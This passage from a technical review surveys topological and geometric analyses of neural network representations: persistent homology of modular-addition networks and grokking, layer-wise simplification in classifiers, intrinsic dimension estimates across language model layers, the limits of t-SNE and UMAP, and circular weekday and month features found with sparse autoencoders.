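where the phases $\phi^L$ and $\phi^R$ are constants that the neuron acquires in training. The researchers group all neurons of the same frequency and treat their joint values for one input pair as a point. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the expression becomes

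$$(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b)\cos\phi - (\sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b)\sin\phi.$$

Every neuron in the group then depends on the same two quantities, and the points form a disc. If the phases vary independently, the group depends on four quantities and the points form a torus. The disc is a flat projection of that torus.

| Shape | Betti numbers | Coordinates of the pair $(a,b)$ | Where it mostly appeared |
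|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1, 0, 0 | $(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b,\ \sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b)$ | first layer of both transformers and the adding network |
| Torus | 1, 2, 1 | $(\cos\theta_a, \sin\theta_a, \cos\theta_b, \sin\theta_b)$ | first layer of the side-by-side network |
| Circle | 1, 1, 0 | $(\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b), \sin(\theta_a+\theta_b))$ | later layers and outputs |

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues computed Betti numbers for 100 training runs of each model, in versions with one, two and three layers. They also compared the phases in 703 trained networks (the main text gives this as the total for all four architectures, but the appendix gives it as the number for each). The phases in the two kinds of transformer had nearly the same distribution. A disc appeared even in the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, where two principal components captured over 99% of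 the variance in a frequency group. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the supposedly different circuits use the same shape, and that the pure clock does not arise naturally in these networks.

Persistent homology classified some output-layer shapes as discs, but every one of these that the researchers checked by hand was really a ring whose small hole the method had missed. A pure clock would put the points on a thin circle with a wide hole, which is much harder to miss. A more serious reservation is that networks can share a shape without sharing every step of the computation. The measure of how the output responds to each embedding still separated the two kinds of transformer fairly well, although some individual networks overlapped. Some neurons in the trainable-attention version also contained a term in $a+b$, which the simple formula lacks. The boundary between disc and torus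 is also less sharp in practice than in the theorem, because almost equal phases produce a torus so flattened that a finite sample looks like a disc.

Betti numbers made it possible to compare hundreds of networks with different frequencies, and to follow the change from disc or torus to circle through the layers, without inspecting each network by eye. Topology's contribution was still narrower than the paper's title might suggest. Fourier analysis, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies, found the frequencies and sorted the neurons into groups, and the proof of the theorem used trigonometry. Without the sorting, the barcode would have mixed several circles together. Betti numbers also cannot distinguish a disc from a line or a solid ball, and they ignore the order of the numbers around a circle, so circles with frequencies 3 and 17 have the same Betti numbers.

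### Loops that appear during training

Networks that learn modular addition often memorise the training examples first and only much later answer new ones correctly, a pattern called grokking. In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) tracked the barcode of the number embeddings during grokking for moduli 113, 149 and 197. In transformers with modulus 197, the longest 1-bar stayed near 0.08 during memorisation, then rose to between 0.20 and 0.25 as accuracy on new examples improved. Networks trained on more examples generalised sooner, and their loops also appeared sooner. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) reports a similar jump, well above the level in a random point cloud. It used persistent homology to check that the circles in PCA plots were not artifacts of projection.

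Tang and colleagues also scrambled some of the training labels. With up to 10% scrambled, the transformers still generalised and the loop still appeared. At 20%, they did not generalise within the 60,000 training steps, and the relation between accuracy and the barcode largely vanished, so long training or memorisation alone does not explain the loop. However, the 0-bars tracked accuracy about as well as the loop did. With 10% of labels scrambled, the rank correlation with accuracy was $-0.91$ for the total length of the 0-bars in the embedding and $0.69$ for the longest loop. Since 0-bars measure the spacing of points, much of the change could be detected without looking for loops.

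The loop would not have given early warning either, because accuracy in the transformers began to change about 1,000 steps before the barcode did, and in networks without attention the two changed together. Fourier analysis also allowed a more direct test of function, because Tang and colleagues could keep or remove the main frequencies and measure the effect on accuracy. A barcode cannot single out those frequencies, since an embedding with several of them winds around several circles at once.

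When they repeated the analysis on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, no dominant loop emerged. The longest bar grew slowly and noisily during training. Digits have no obvious circular order, so MNIST is a useful contrast with modular addition, but this also means the clear result depends on a task whose answers form a circle.

### Classifiers and the number of holes

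A classifier has a different job. It must bring together inputs of the same class, however scattered or entangled they are at the start, and separate them from the rest. Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed that it does so by simplifying the topology of each class layer by layer. They tested this on artificial data with known Betti numbers:

- nine discs inside a larger disc with nine holes cut out for them
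- nine pairs of interlocked solid rings, with one ring of each pair in each class
- nine sets of nested spheres, each with a sphere of one class trapped between a larger sphere and a ball of the other.

The networks had roughly four to ten layers, most of them 15 neurons wide, and the researchers trained at least 30 of each design until they made almost no errors. The Betti numbers fell from layer to layer in nearly all cases, usually to those of a single piece without holes, though interlocked rings took longest to simplify. Some of this follows from the training, since a network that gives all members of a class nearly the same output must end with them in one cluster. The more informative result is that the early layers mainly bent and stretched the data, while most of the pieces and holes disappeared in later layers. In shallower networks, the reduction was concentrated in the final layers.

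To measure this, Naitzat and colleagues connected each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours and defined distance as the number of steps between points on the resulting graph. Uniformly enlarging or shrinking the data therefore doesn't change the result. They chose $k$ so that the input had the correct number of pieces, and then a scale $\varepsilon$ that gave the correct numbers of loops and voids. They used $\varepsilon=2.5$ for all three datasets, with $k=14$ for the discs and $k=35$ for the other two. They kept these values for every later layer so that the layers were comparable, but the correct answer is known only for the input, and the same settings may not be right once the network has deformed the data.

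The activation function, the nonlinear step applied to each neuron's value, strongly affected how fast the Betti numbers fell. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, reduced them fastest, and the S-shaped function tanh slowest. Naitzat and colleagues explain that tanh is continuous and has a continuous inverse, so it can't create or destroy holes, whereas ReLU can collapse a whole region to a point. They attribute the reductions with tanh to rounding in computer arithmetic.

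Leaky ReLU is a problem for this explanation. It multiplies negative numbers by 0.2 instead of replacing them with zero, so it is continuous and reversible like tanh, yet it simplified the data much faster. A more likely reason is that the measurement responds to geometry as well as topology. If a layer squeezes two separate pieces close together, their points become neighbours in the graph and the count of pieces falls by one, even though the pieces never touch in exact arithmetic. The experiments show that networks make classes look simpler at a given resolution, which is a weaker claim than saying that networks change the underlying topology.

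The choice of scale matters even more with real data, where nobody knows the input's true Betti numbers. Naitzat and colleagues reduced MNIST images to 50 principal components and trained ten-layer networks to separate one digit from the others. The table gives the sum of the first three Betti numbers for the digit 0 at the input, layer 5 and layer 10.

| Activation function | Scale 1.5 | Scale 2.5 | Scale 3.5 |
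|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 525 → 145 → 9 | 6 → 14 → 4 | 1 → 1 → 3 |
| leaky ReLU | 525 → 16 → 1 | 6 → 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 → 1 |
| ReLU | 525 → 6 → 1 | 6 → 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 → 1 |

The simplification is dramatic at the smallest scale, but at the largest there is nothing to simplify, and with tanh the count even rises at the end. A similar trend appears in measurements of radio signals from stars, where the task was to identify pulsars.

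Several later studies have also reported simplification in ordinary feedforward networks, but its timing depends partly on what else a network has to preserve. Shaw, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks*, tested a design that passes information in both directions and can roughly reconstruct an input from its output. Merging everything early would make that reconstruction harder. On the nine-disc data, with 30 training runs per design, predictive coding networks merged the discs 3.6 layers later on average than feedforward networks of the same size and accuracy. Among the predictive coding designs, larger ones merged the discs later, and those that merged them later tended to reconstruct inputs better (a rank correlation of $-0.58$ between depth of merging and reconstruction error).

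Their MNIST test is much weaker support. It covered one digit and a few designs, and they concentrated on scales of 0.2 and 0.3 because smaller scales left the points fragmented and larger ones joined them almost immediately. The number of separate pieces did fall through the layers. In both studies, the downward trend holds on simple real datasets over some range of scales, but neither study establishes how many pieces or holes those datasets have.

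### Language models

No one knows in advance how many loops a language model's activations should contain across several hundred unrelated prompts. Studies of such models therefore look for changes in the barcode between training steps or layers, instead of comparing it with a correct answer.

*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* examines fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a particular purpose through further training. The researchers fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on examples of helpful answers, harmless answers or a mixture. At each saved checkpoint, they ran a fixed set of prompts, recorded the activation at each prompt's last token, and measured how much the barcode had changed since the previous checkpoint. Most of the change came early. To test whether this was chance, they shuffled the order of the checkpoints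 and recalculated the share of change in the first third. That share was significantly larger in the real order than in the shuffled orders for 11 of 12 combinations of model and training data.

This null model tests only the timing. These clouds drifted or changed size early in training, and that alone would be enough to reject the null. The case for topology therefore depends on the later changes in the 1-bars, which were not matched by changes in the cloud's centre, variance or mean pairwise distance. Even those later changes may not reflect a meaningful loop, because the distance between barcodes adds up changes in all the bars. Many small shifts among the short bars, which appear even in random data, could keep the total high.

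The comparison of training data is discouraging for the use of barcodes to monitor safety training. The researchers repeated the early phase with three random seeds for three of the models, and the barcodes did not differ detectably between helpful, harmless and mixed training ($p$-values from 0.92 to 0.998). Differences appeared by the end of training, but these came from single runs, so they might be ordinary variation between runs. The three models without earlier instruction training refused about 2–3% of harmful prompts throughout, so their barcodes changed without any visible change in that behaviour.

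*Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models* (Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) followed loops through four 32-layer models, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Its method, zigzag persistence, connects each prompt to its nearest neighbours at every layer and checks which connections survive into the next. Each bar records how many layers a loop lasts, not the range of distances over which it exists. Loops that formed in the early layers tended to disappear quickly, while those that formed in the middle layers lasted longest. Many new loops formed in the last two or three layers, as the model rearranged the prompts to produce its output.

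The number of loops means little by itself. Gardinazzi and colleagues used four neighbours per prompt, a setting they chose because it produced the most holes. A graph of 500 prompts built this way has at least 1,000 connections, and therefore more than 500 independent loops before triangles fill any of them, even if the points are random. The lifetimes are more informative because they show when prompts keep the same neighbours from layer to layer. A simpler measure of neighbour overlap might show much the same.

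They also used zigzag persistence to choose which layers to remove, picking those where the loops changed little. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, this lowered Mistral 7B's score from 62.4% to 53.2%, while removing the same number of layers using two existing similarity measures lowered it to 38.2%. For Llama 3, all the methods gave the same results. The existing measures did better for Pythia on both tests reported for it, and for Llama 2 on MMLU. Zigzag persistence is thus a reasonable guide to which layers are dispensable, but it is not consistently better than the existing measures.

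Neither language-model study identified a named concept from its main results. Gardinazzi and colleagues illustrate their method with a toy example using the calendar months, but their findings concern the statistics of many loops. The fine-tuning study doesn't link any loop to a property such as honesty or refusal either. In modular addition, researchers can label the circle because they know what every point represents.

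Neuroscience offers a stronger example of the evidence such a claim requires. Grid cells in a rat's brain fire at regularly spaced locations as the animal moves, and a leading theory of their wiring predicted that their joint activity would lie on a torus. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded six groups of these cells in three rats. While the rats explored an open arena, all six groups had the one piece, two loops and one void of a torus, and the bars for these features were longer than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data. Movement over the torus matched the rat's movement through the arena. The torus appeared again on a wheel-shaped track. It also appeared during sleep, in five of the six groups in REM sleep and four in slow-wave sleep. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity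 during 1-D behavior* reports the same shape in mice running on a wheel with their heads fixed, using two different recording techniques. The origin of the torus is still open to question, since di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, found that rhythmic brain activity plays a key role in its appearance.

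## Intrinsic dimension and two-dimensional maps

Intrinsic dimension distinguishes shapes that Betti numbers cannot, such as a line, a disc and a solid ball. Manifold learning is a family of methods that treat high-dimensional data as points on or near a manifold of much lower dimension. Its two main uses are estimating that intrinsic dimension and drawing the data in two dimensions. Both usually start from each point's nearest neighbours.

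### Dimension from two neighbours

Suppose the points around some activation are spread evenly over a patch of a $d$-dimensional manifold, and let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. The volume of a ball grows as its radius to the power $d$, so the chance that the nearest neighbour lies within $r_2/t$ is $t^{-d}$. With $m = r_2/r_1$,

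$$P(m > t) = t^{-d}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{mean of } \ln m = \frac{1}{d}.$$

If $\ln m$ averages 0.1 over the whole cloud, the dimension is 10. The density of the points cancels out, so it can vary across the cloud as long as it is nearly constant within the distance $r_2$ of each point.

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues introduced this estimator as TWO-NN in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2017). They fit a straight line to the distribution of $\ln m$ instead of taking the mean, and they drop the 10% of points with the largest ratios. With 2,500 points, TWO-NN gave 13.91 for a 14-dimensional cube and 2.01 for a sheet rolled up in three dimensions. For a 20-dimensional cloud with many outliers, it gave 6.05 before they dropped the largest ratios and 22.16 afterward.

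High intrinsic dimensions are harder to estimate. The typical ratio $e^{1/d}$ is 2.72 on a line, 1.11 in ten dimensions and 1.01 in a hundred, so small errors in the ratio matter more as the dimension rises. The number of points needed is a bigger problem. Halving the distance to the nearest neighbour takes four times as many points on a surface, about a thousand times as many in ten dimensions and about $10^{15}$ times as many in fifty. With any realistic sample, the nearest neighbours in a high-dimensional cloud are far away, and points are unlikely to be evenly spread over that distance. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, drew 5,000 points at a time from balls of known dimension. TWO-NN and a related estimator underestimated the dimension by more as the true dimension rose.

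Noise has the opposite effect. If 700 points are scattered around a circle of radius 1, adjacent points are about 0.009 apart along the circle. Noise of standard deviation 0.01 in each of 50 dimensions would by itself put any two points about 0.1 apart. The noise therefore largely determines which points are nearest, and the estimate comes out far above one. At larger distances, the shape of the circle matters more than the noise. In $d$ dimensions, doubling the number of neighbours multiplies the distance that contains them by $2^{1/d}$. On this circle the 64th neighbour is about 0.30 away and the 128th about 0.58, which corresponds to a dimension of about 1.1. Neither estimate is wrong, because the cloud has one dimension at a coarse scale and many at a fine scale.

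A dimension estimate is therefore of little use without the scale at which it was measured. Facco and colleagues vary the scale by discarding points, which leaves the remaining neighbours further apart. For a plane with slight noise in 20 other directions, they got a stable estimate of 2 with about 1,000 points and higher estimates with more. With very few points the estimate fell towards 1, since two points always lie on a line. Gride, a method introduced by Denti, Doimo and colleagues in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2021), uses all the points and varies the scale by comparing more distant neighbours, such as the 64th and the 128th. Most recent studies of language models use either TWO-NN or Gride.

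### When the points form clusters

The 700 weekday sentences from the start of this report would pose a different problem. Each activation has 99 others for the same day. If each day forms a tight cluster, those 99 are its nearest neighbours. TWO-NN then measures how sentences about the same day differ from one another, and the ring of days does not affect the result.

Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, tested this with text from Wikipedia. They built sets of 10,000 passages that all ended in a noun, and varied the number of different nouns from one to 10,000. If each noun ends $m$ passages and the estimator compares neighbours $k/2$ and $k$, there are three cases:

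- If $k < m$, both neighbours can share the noun, and the estimate describes how one word varies with context.
- If $k/2 \ge m$, both must end in other nouns, and the estimate describes how different nouns are arranged.
- In between, it mixes the two.

In all eight models tested, the estimates switched from one behaviour to the other at $k = m$, as predicted. Adding nouns also had opposite effects, lowering the estimate for sets with few nouns and raising it for sets with many.

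The number of different words in each sample can reverse a comparison of intrinsic dimension. In Qwen3-8B, nouns appeared to have a much higher dimension than prepositions, but the noun sample contained over 2,600 different words and the preposition sample about 43. At the chosen scale of $k = 128$, the noun estimate came from comparing different words, while the preposition estimate came mostly from comparing repeated uses of the same word. When Osman and colleagues used 25 nouns and 25 prepositions, with 400 uses of each word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

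### The rise and fall across layers

In 2019, Ansuini and colleagues reported that the estimated intrinsic dimension of representations rises and then falls through the layers of image classifiers, and that a lower value in the last hidden layer correlated with better performance on new images. In 2023, Valeriani and colleagues found that the dimension peaks early and then dips in transformers trained on images and proteins. They found the most meaningful information in the layers where it dips.

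Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, came to nearly the opposite view for language. They tested five models of 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, each with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per layer, on 20-word sequences from three text collections. The intrinsic dimension was in the tens in most layers. In four of the models, it began to rise around layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen again by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23.

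Two controls link the peak to learned language. It largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled the words, and it grew during the training of Pythia, a model whose intermediate versions are public. The peak also coincides with a change in what probes can recover from the activations. Sentence length becomes harder to recover as the dimension rises, whereas probes for scrambled word order or an out-of-place word, and classifiers for sentiment and toxic language, reach roughly their best accuracy during the peak. In OPT, both the peak and these changes occur in later layers, which makes a coincidence of layer number less likely.

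Cheng and colleagues also found that an earlier peak went with better next-token prediction (a rank correlation of 0.65 between onset and prediction error, $p = 0.01$). A higher peak did too, but less clearly ($-0.46$, $p = 0.09$). The 15 data points behind each correlation come from only five models, each measured on three text collections, so neither correlation would justify choosing a model by its dimension profile.

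Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, found the peak again in six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They also compared sentences such as "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting" with versions that replace "and" with "that", which nests one clause inside the other. The nested versions had a higher dimension from around the peak onwards. Since only the conjunction differed, vocabulary cannot explain this result. Sentences with a clause in the middle ("The potters that the politicians advised were waiting") had a higher dimension than simpler equivalents only until the peak, and in four of the six models the order then reversed. Ambiguous sentences had only a slightly higher dimension than unambiguous ones.

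Other recent estimates are similar. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peak dimensions of 19 to 22 for six smaller models, or 1–3% of their number of coordinates. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports a range of 5 to 38 for models with 768 to 4,096 coordinates. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) followed an 8-billion-parameter model as it worked through logic problems in writing. The dimension stayed near 10 throughout, but a sample of only 256 problems could miss some higher-dimensional structure.

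There is less agreement on what intrinsic dimension predicts. *Geometry of Decision Making* finds that a lower dimension in the last layer is weakly associated with better accuracy among Llama models. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) compares several model families and finds that dimension alone does not reliably predict reasoning performance. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) uses models' activations for image captions to predict human brain activity, and finds that the best layers for this come after the high-dimensional phase.

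### Why the true dimension cannot rise

Schulte and Rügamer have a more basic objection to the rising half of the curve. Nearly every operation in a neural network is Lipschitz, meaning it cannot stretch the distance between two points by more than a fixed factor. (Standard attention meets this condition only if its inputs are bounded.) Such a map cannot spread a line out into a surface, so the true dimension can only stay the same or fall from one layer to the next. For text, the true dimension is zero at every layer, because there are only countably many possible prompts and they produce separate points.

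The estimate can rise anyway, because a network layer can enlarge small differences until they exceed the distance between neighbouring points. For example, points sampled a centimetre apart on a ribbon a millimetre wide look like a line, even though the ribbon is a surface. Stretching the ribbon to a width of a metre makes the same points look like a surface.

In three language models, Schulte and Rügamer found that near and far neighbours moved away by similar amounts in the early layers. This brought the ratios of their distances closer to one and so raised the estimate. The dimension profile also closely followed a simpler quantity, the entropy of the variance. If $p_i$ is the share of the total variance along the $i$-th principal component, this is

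$$S = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

which is low when a few directions hold most of the variance and high when many share it. They suggest reading the profile as a measure of how widely the activations spread over linear directions.

Osman and colleagues found the peak whether the estimator compared uses of the same word or of different words, so clustering by word does not explain it. They also found a second, sharper peak in the late layers, but only for sets near the switch at $k = m$, and they consider it an artefact. The smaller second peak that Cheng and colleagues saw near the end of their models might have a similar cause.

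### One manifold or several pieces

A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested whether this holds for the vectors that four language models assign to tokens before adding any context. They counted the other tokens within radius $r$ of each token. On a $d$-dimensional manifold, this count grows roughly as $r^d$, so a plot of its logarithm against $\ln r$ is roughly a straight line with slope $d$. A significant change of slope is evidence against a manifold. They also tested a looser model in which the slope may fall at larger distances, as it does for a ribbon, but never rise.

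| Model | Tokens | Reject a manifold | Reject the looser model (small / large radius) | Expected by chance at $p < 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 / 7 | 50 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 / 1 | 32 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 / 2 | 32 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 / 0 | 50 |

The last column is the number of tokens divided by 1,000. Robinson and colleagues say that their $p$-values account for multiple testing, but not how. If the individual values are uncorrected, the number of rejections is close to what chance would produce. Seven rejections across the four models would still survive a strict correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tokens. The smallest $p$-value for Llemma, for the token "clojure", is about $4 \times 10^{-9}$. Seven rejections would be enough to rule out a smooth, gently curved manifold, but not to show that irregular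 tokens are common. A sharply curved manifold could also fail the test.

Robinson and colleagues' other argument is that the estimated dimension varies greatly from token to token. For Mistral at small radii, the middle half of the estimates runs from 9 to 220. But the estimates are too unreliable to make this strong evidence. For Llemma, the median is 4,096, the full number of coordinates, and 32,016 points are far too few to establish a dimension that high. Robinson and colleagues also predict that prompts containing irregular tokens will get less stable answers, but they do not test this.

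A layer's activations may plausibly form several pieces of different dimension rather than one manifold. Schulte and Rügamer cite evidence that image classes lie on separate manifolds whose estimated dimensions differ. McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Manifold Bandits*, make a similar assumption about language models. To choose problems for further training, they divide a model's activations into groups and subgroups, and stop dividing when a group is connected and has a low TWO-NN dimension estimate. If activations do form separate pieces, a single dimension estimate for a whole layer averages over pieces that may have little in common.

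### Telling AI-written text from human text

In 2023, Tulchinskii and colleagues proposed using intrinsic dimension to detect machine-written text. They passed a text through a language model, treated the activation for each token as a point, and estimated the dimension of the cloud of points. Their method uses the 0-bars of persistent homology, whose total length equals that of the minimum spanning tree and grows as $n^{1-1/d}$ for $n$ points in $d$ dimensions. Human writing in several European languages had an estimated dimension of about 9, and machine writing was about 1.5 lower.

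The dimension estimate depends on small differences in the tree's length. Doubling the number of tokens multiplies that length by 1.85 if the dimension is 9 and by 1.82 if it is 7.5. The machine-written texts also came from models no later than the GPT-3.5 generation, so the gap may not hold for the models of 2026. The results of Osman and colleagues suggest another concern, although they studied last words across many passages rather than all the words of one text. If machine text repeats its vocabulary more, the estimate may partly reflect repetition, which is easier to measure directly. A fair test on current models would match human and machine texts for length, subject and variety of vocabulary.

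### What t-SNE and UMAP preserve

Most published pictures of activation clouds that do not use PCA use t-SNE or UMAP. Both place points on a page so that neighbours in the original space stay neighbours. For each pair of points, t-SNE begins with

$$p_{j|i} \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_i - x_j\|^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right),$$

which is the probability that point $i$ would pick $j$ as a neighbour. It sets each width $\sigma_i$ separately so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, often 30, a setting known as the perplexity. After averaging the two directions to get $p_{ij}$, it defines a similar probability on the page, $q_{ij} \propto 1/(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)$, and moves the points to minimise

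$$\sum_{i \ne j} p_{ij} \ln \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

The size of a cluster on the map means little because $\sigma_i$ is small in dense regions and large in sparse ones, so a tight cluster and a loose one with the same number of points end up about the same size. The distance between clusters also means little because the weights of distant clusters are all close to zero. If $\sigma_i$ is 1, a cluster 10 units away has a weight of about $e^{-50}$ and one 20 units away about $e^{-200}$, and this difference is too small to have much effect on how far away the map places them. The width of a gap depends mainly on how strongly the method pushes non-neighbours apart.

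UMAP has a different formula but shares these limits. It gives each link a weight of $\exp(-(d_{ij}-\rho_i)/\sigma_i)$, where $\rho_i$ is the distance from point $i$ to its nearest neighbour. Subtracting $\rho_i$ gives even an isolated point at least one link of full strength. The method then pulls linked points together and pushes others apart. Applied to seven tight weekday clusters, either method would show seven separate groups, and their order around the page would depend largely on the starting positions. The presence or absence of a weekday ring on such a map would therefore be weak evidence about whether the model contains one.

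The maps can also show clusters that are not in the data. In 2016, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson ran t-SNE with a perplexity of 2 on 500 points from a single 100-dimensional Gaussian cloud, and the points appeared to form distinct groups. Robinson and colleagues point out that UMAP fits some smooth shape to any data and gives no indication when the data have no such shape.

In 2023, Chari and Pachter trained a network to arrange gene-activity data from single cells in the outline of an elephant. By their measures, the elephant preserved the data about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did, and they concluded that such maps are largely arbitrary. Lause, Berens and Kobak replied in 2024 that those measures did not assess what the maps are for. They agreed that t-SNE and UMAP do not preserve distances, but showed that both preserve far more of each cell's neighbours and group cells of the same type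 far better than the elephant does.

The noisy circle in 50 dimensions supports the defenders. Ordinary persistent homology missed its loop, and Damrich and colleagues report that a map designed to preserve Euclidean distances also showed almost no hole, while both t-SNE and UMAP showed a clear ring. This success led the researchers to compute barcodes from neighbour graphs.

Neighbour information can be useful even when the map is not. The researchers who found the torus in rat grid cells used UMAP's link weights to define the distances for their barcodes, so their evidence did not depend on how a torus looks when flattened. McKenzie and colleagues look for clusters on a UMAP projection, but they estimate dimension and check connectedness before projecting, so gaps introduced by the map cannot affect those results.

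## The weekday circle and features with more than one dimension

The weekday ring is easy to miss in a plot of a model's activations, because the activations also vary with topic, grammar and everything else in the sentence. Engels and colleagues avoided this problem by taking small groups of directions from a sparse autoencoder and looking for shapes in one group at a time. They found circles for the days and months in two language models, although their method used no information about the calendar.

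### From SAE directions to a ring

The method relies on a guess about how an SAE handles a circle. With only two directions for the circle's plane, the SAE would need both of them for almost every day, and the sparsity penalty makes that costly. With more directions available, it should spread them around the circle so that only a few are active for any one day. Neighbouring directions would then have high cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular). The search therefore has three steps:

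1. Group the SAE's directions into clusters by cosine similarity.
2. Rebuild the activations using only the directions in one cluster, leaving out inputs that activate none of them.
3. Plot the principal components of the rebuilt points and look for a shape.

On artificial data containing two circles in separate planes, this recovered both circles almost exactly.

For GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the researchers divided about 25,000 directions from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly 500 by eye. Three stood out, with the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each arranged in order around a ring. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 of 2,700 clusters and found the days and months again, but no other obviously interesting case. In Mistral, the word "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

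The days are unlikely to have fallen in calendar order by chance. Seven items can go around a ring in 360 orders if starting point and direction are ignored. The researchers looked at four principal components, which form six pairs, so a random arrangement would show calendar order in at least one pair no more than about one time in 60. Twelve months can go around a ring in about 20 million orders. The SAE also did not create the circle. When the researchers gave Mistral questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and projected its ordinary activations onto the plane they had found, the days again formed a circle. PCA without an SAE also showed circles at many layers of Mistral and Llama 3 8B.

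The ring usually appears in the second and third components. The first component measures intensity, which also sets the distance from the centre of the ring, so Engels and colleagues suggest thinking of the whole shape as a cone. The surface of a cone has no hole if it includes the tip, so a persistent homology barcode would show a long-lived loop only if few points had low intensity.

### When two dimensions make one feature

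Any two numbers can be plotted in a plane, so a flat picture does not show that a model has a two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift of the axes, its coordinates split into two parts $a$ and $b$ that meet at least one of these conditions:

- The parts are independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. The feature is then separable.
- For some of the inputs $b$ is exactly zero, and the remaining inputs lie elsewhere. The feature is then a mixture.

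An irreducible feature meets neither condition under any rotation. Real activations are too noisy for an exact test, so the researchers use two indices. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between $a$ and $b$ over all rotations, where mutual information measures how much one part reveals about the other. A low value means that the feature is nearly separable. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow band:

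$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\Big).$$

Here $v$ sets the direction of the band, $c$ its position and $\epsilon$ its relative width, which was 0.1 in the main tests. The table applies both ideas to idealised examples.

| Feature | Separable? | Mixture index |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot code for three equally common dog breeds | no | 67% |
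| Gaussian cloud | yes | 8% |
| Latitude and longitude, evenly spread and independent | yes | 11% |
| Evenly filled circle | no | 22% |
| Seven equally spaced points on a circle | no | 29% |

A one-hot code has one coordinate per category, equal to 1 for the category present and 0 for the rest. Three such codes are the corners of a triangle, and a band along one side contains two of them, so the feature is a mixture of simpler features. A Gaussian cloud is separable because some rotation always makes its coordinates independent. Engels and colleagues suggest latitude and longitude as another separable pair, since a place has both but neither determines the other. In real geography, however, the two can be dependent. On the US mainland, a place at 26 degrees north must be in Florida or southern Texas, so knowing its latitude narrows down its longitude considerably.

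The evenly filled circle is irreducible, but the last row shows a problem with the definition. The days in these plots form seven clusters with almost nothing between them. A line through two neighbouring days contains two-sevenths of the points and misses the rest, which is enough to meet the strict definition of a mixture. Seven exact points are therefore reducible, even when they are arranged in a circle. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that they had to relax their definitions for real data, and that the resulting measures give a degree of reducibility that may be subjective.

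The researchers combined the two indices into one score and ranked all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters. The days cluster ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. When they combined the indices another way, the ranks were 8th, 12th and 105th. The score is therefore useful for narrowing down which clusters to inspect, but not for identifying circles automatically, especially since the researchers had already chosen these three clusters by eye. Small clusters may also rank too high, because the researchers estimated mutual information by counting points in a 40-by-40 grid, and such estimates tend to be too large when there are few points.

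Engels and colleagues say they don't know why they found so few interpretable cases. They may have failed to recognise some, their clustering may have missed others, and features with more than two dimensions would not show up clearly in a flat plot. Or such features may be rare.

### One circle or seven directions?

To make room for circles, Engels and colleagues propose a multi-dimensional superposition hypothesis, in which an activation is the sum

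$$h = \sum_i V_i f_i .$$

Each $f_i$ is an irreducible feature with few dimensions that is inactive for most inputs, and the matrix $V_i$ places it in its own subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others. The number of subspaces that fit provably still grows exponentially with the width of the model, but the exponent in the proven lower bound is inversely proportional to the square of the feature's dimension, so for planes it is a quarter of what it is for single directions. The proven upper bound is much higher, so it is unknown how much an extra dimension actually reduces the number of subspaces that fit.

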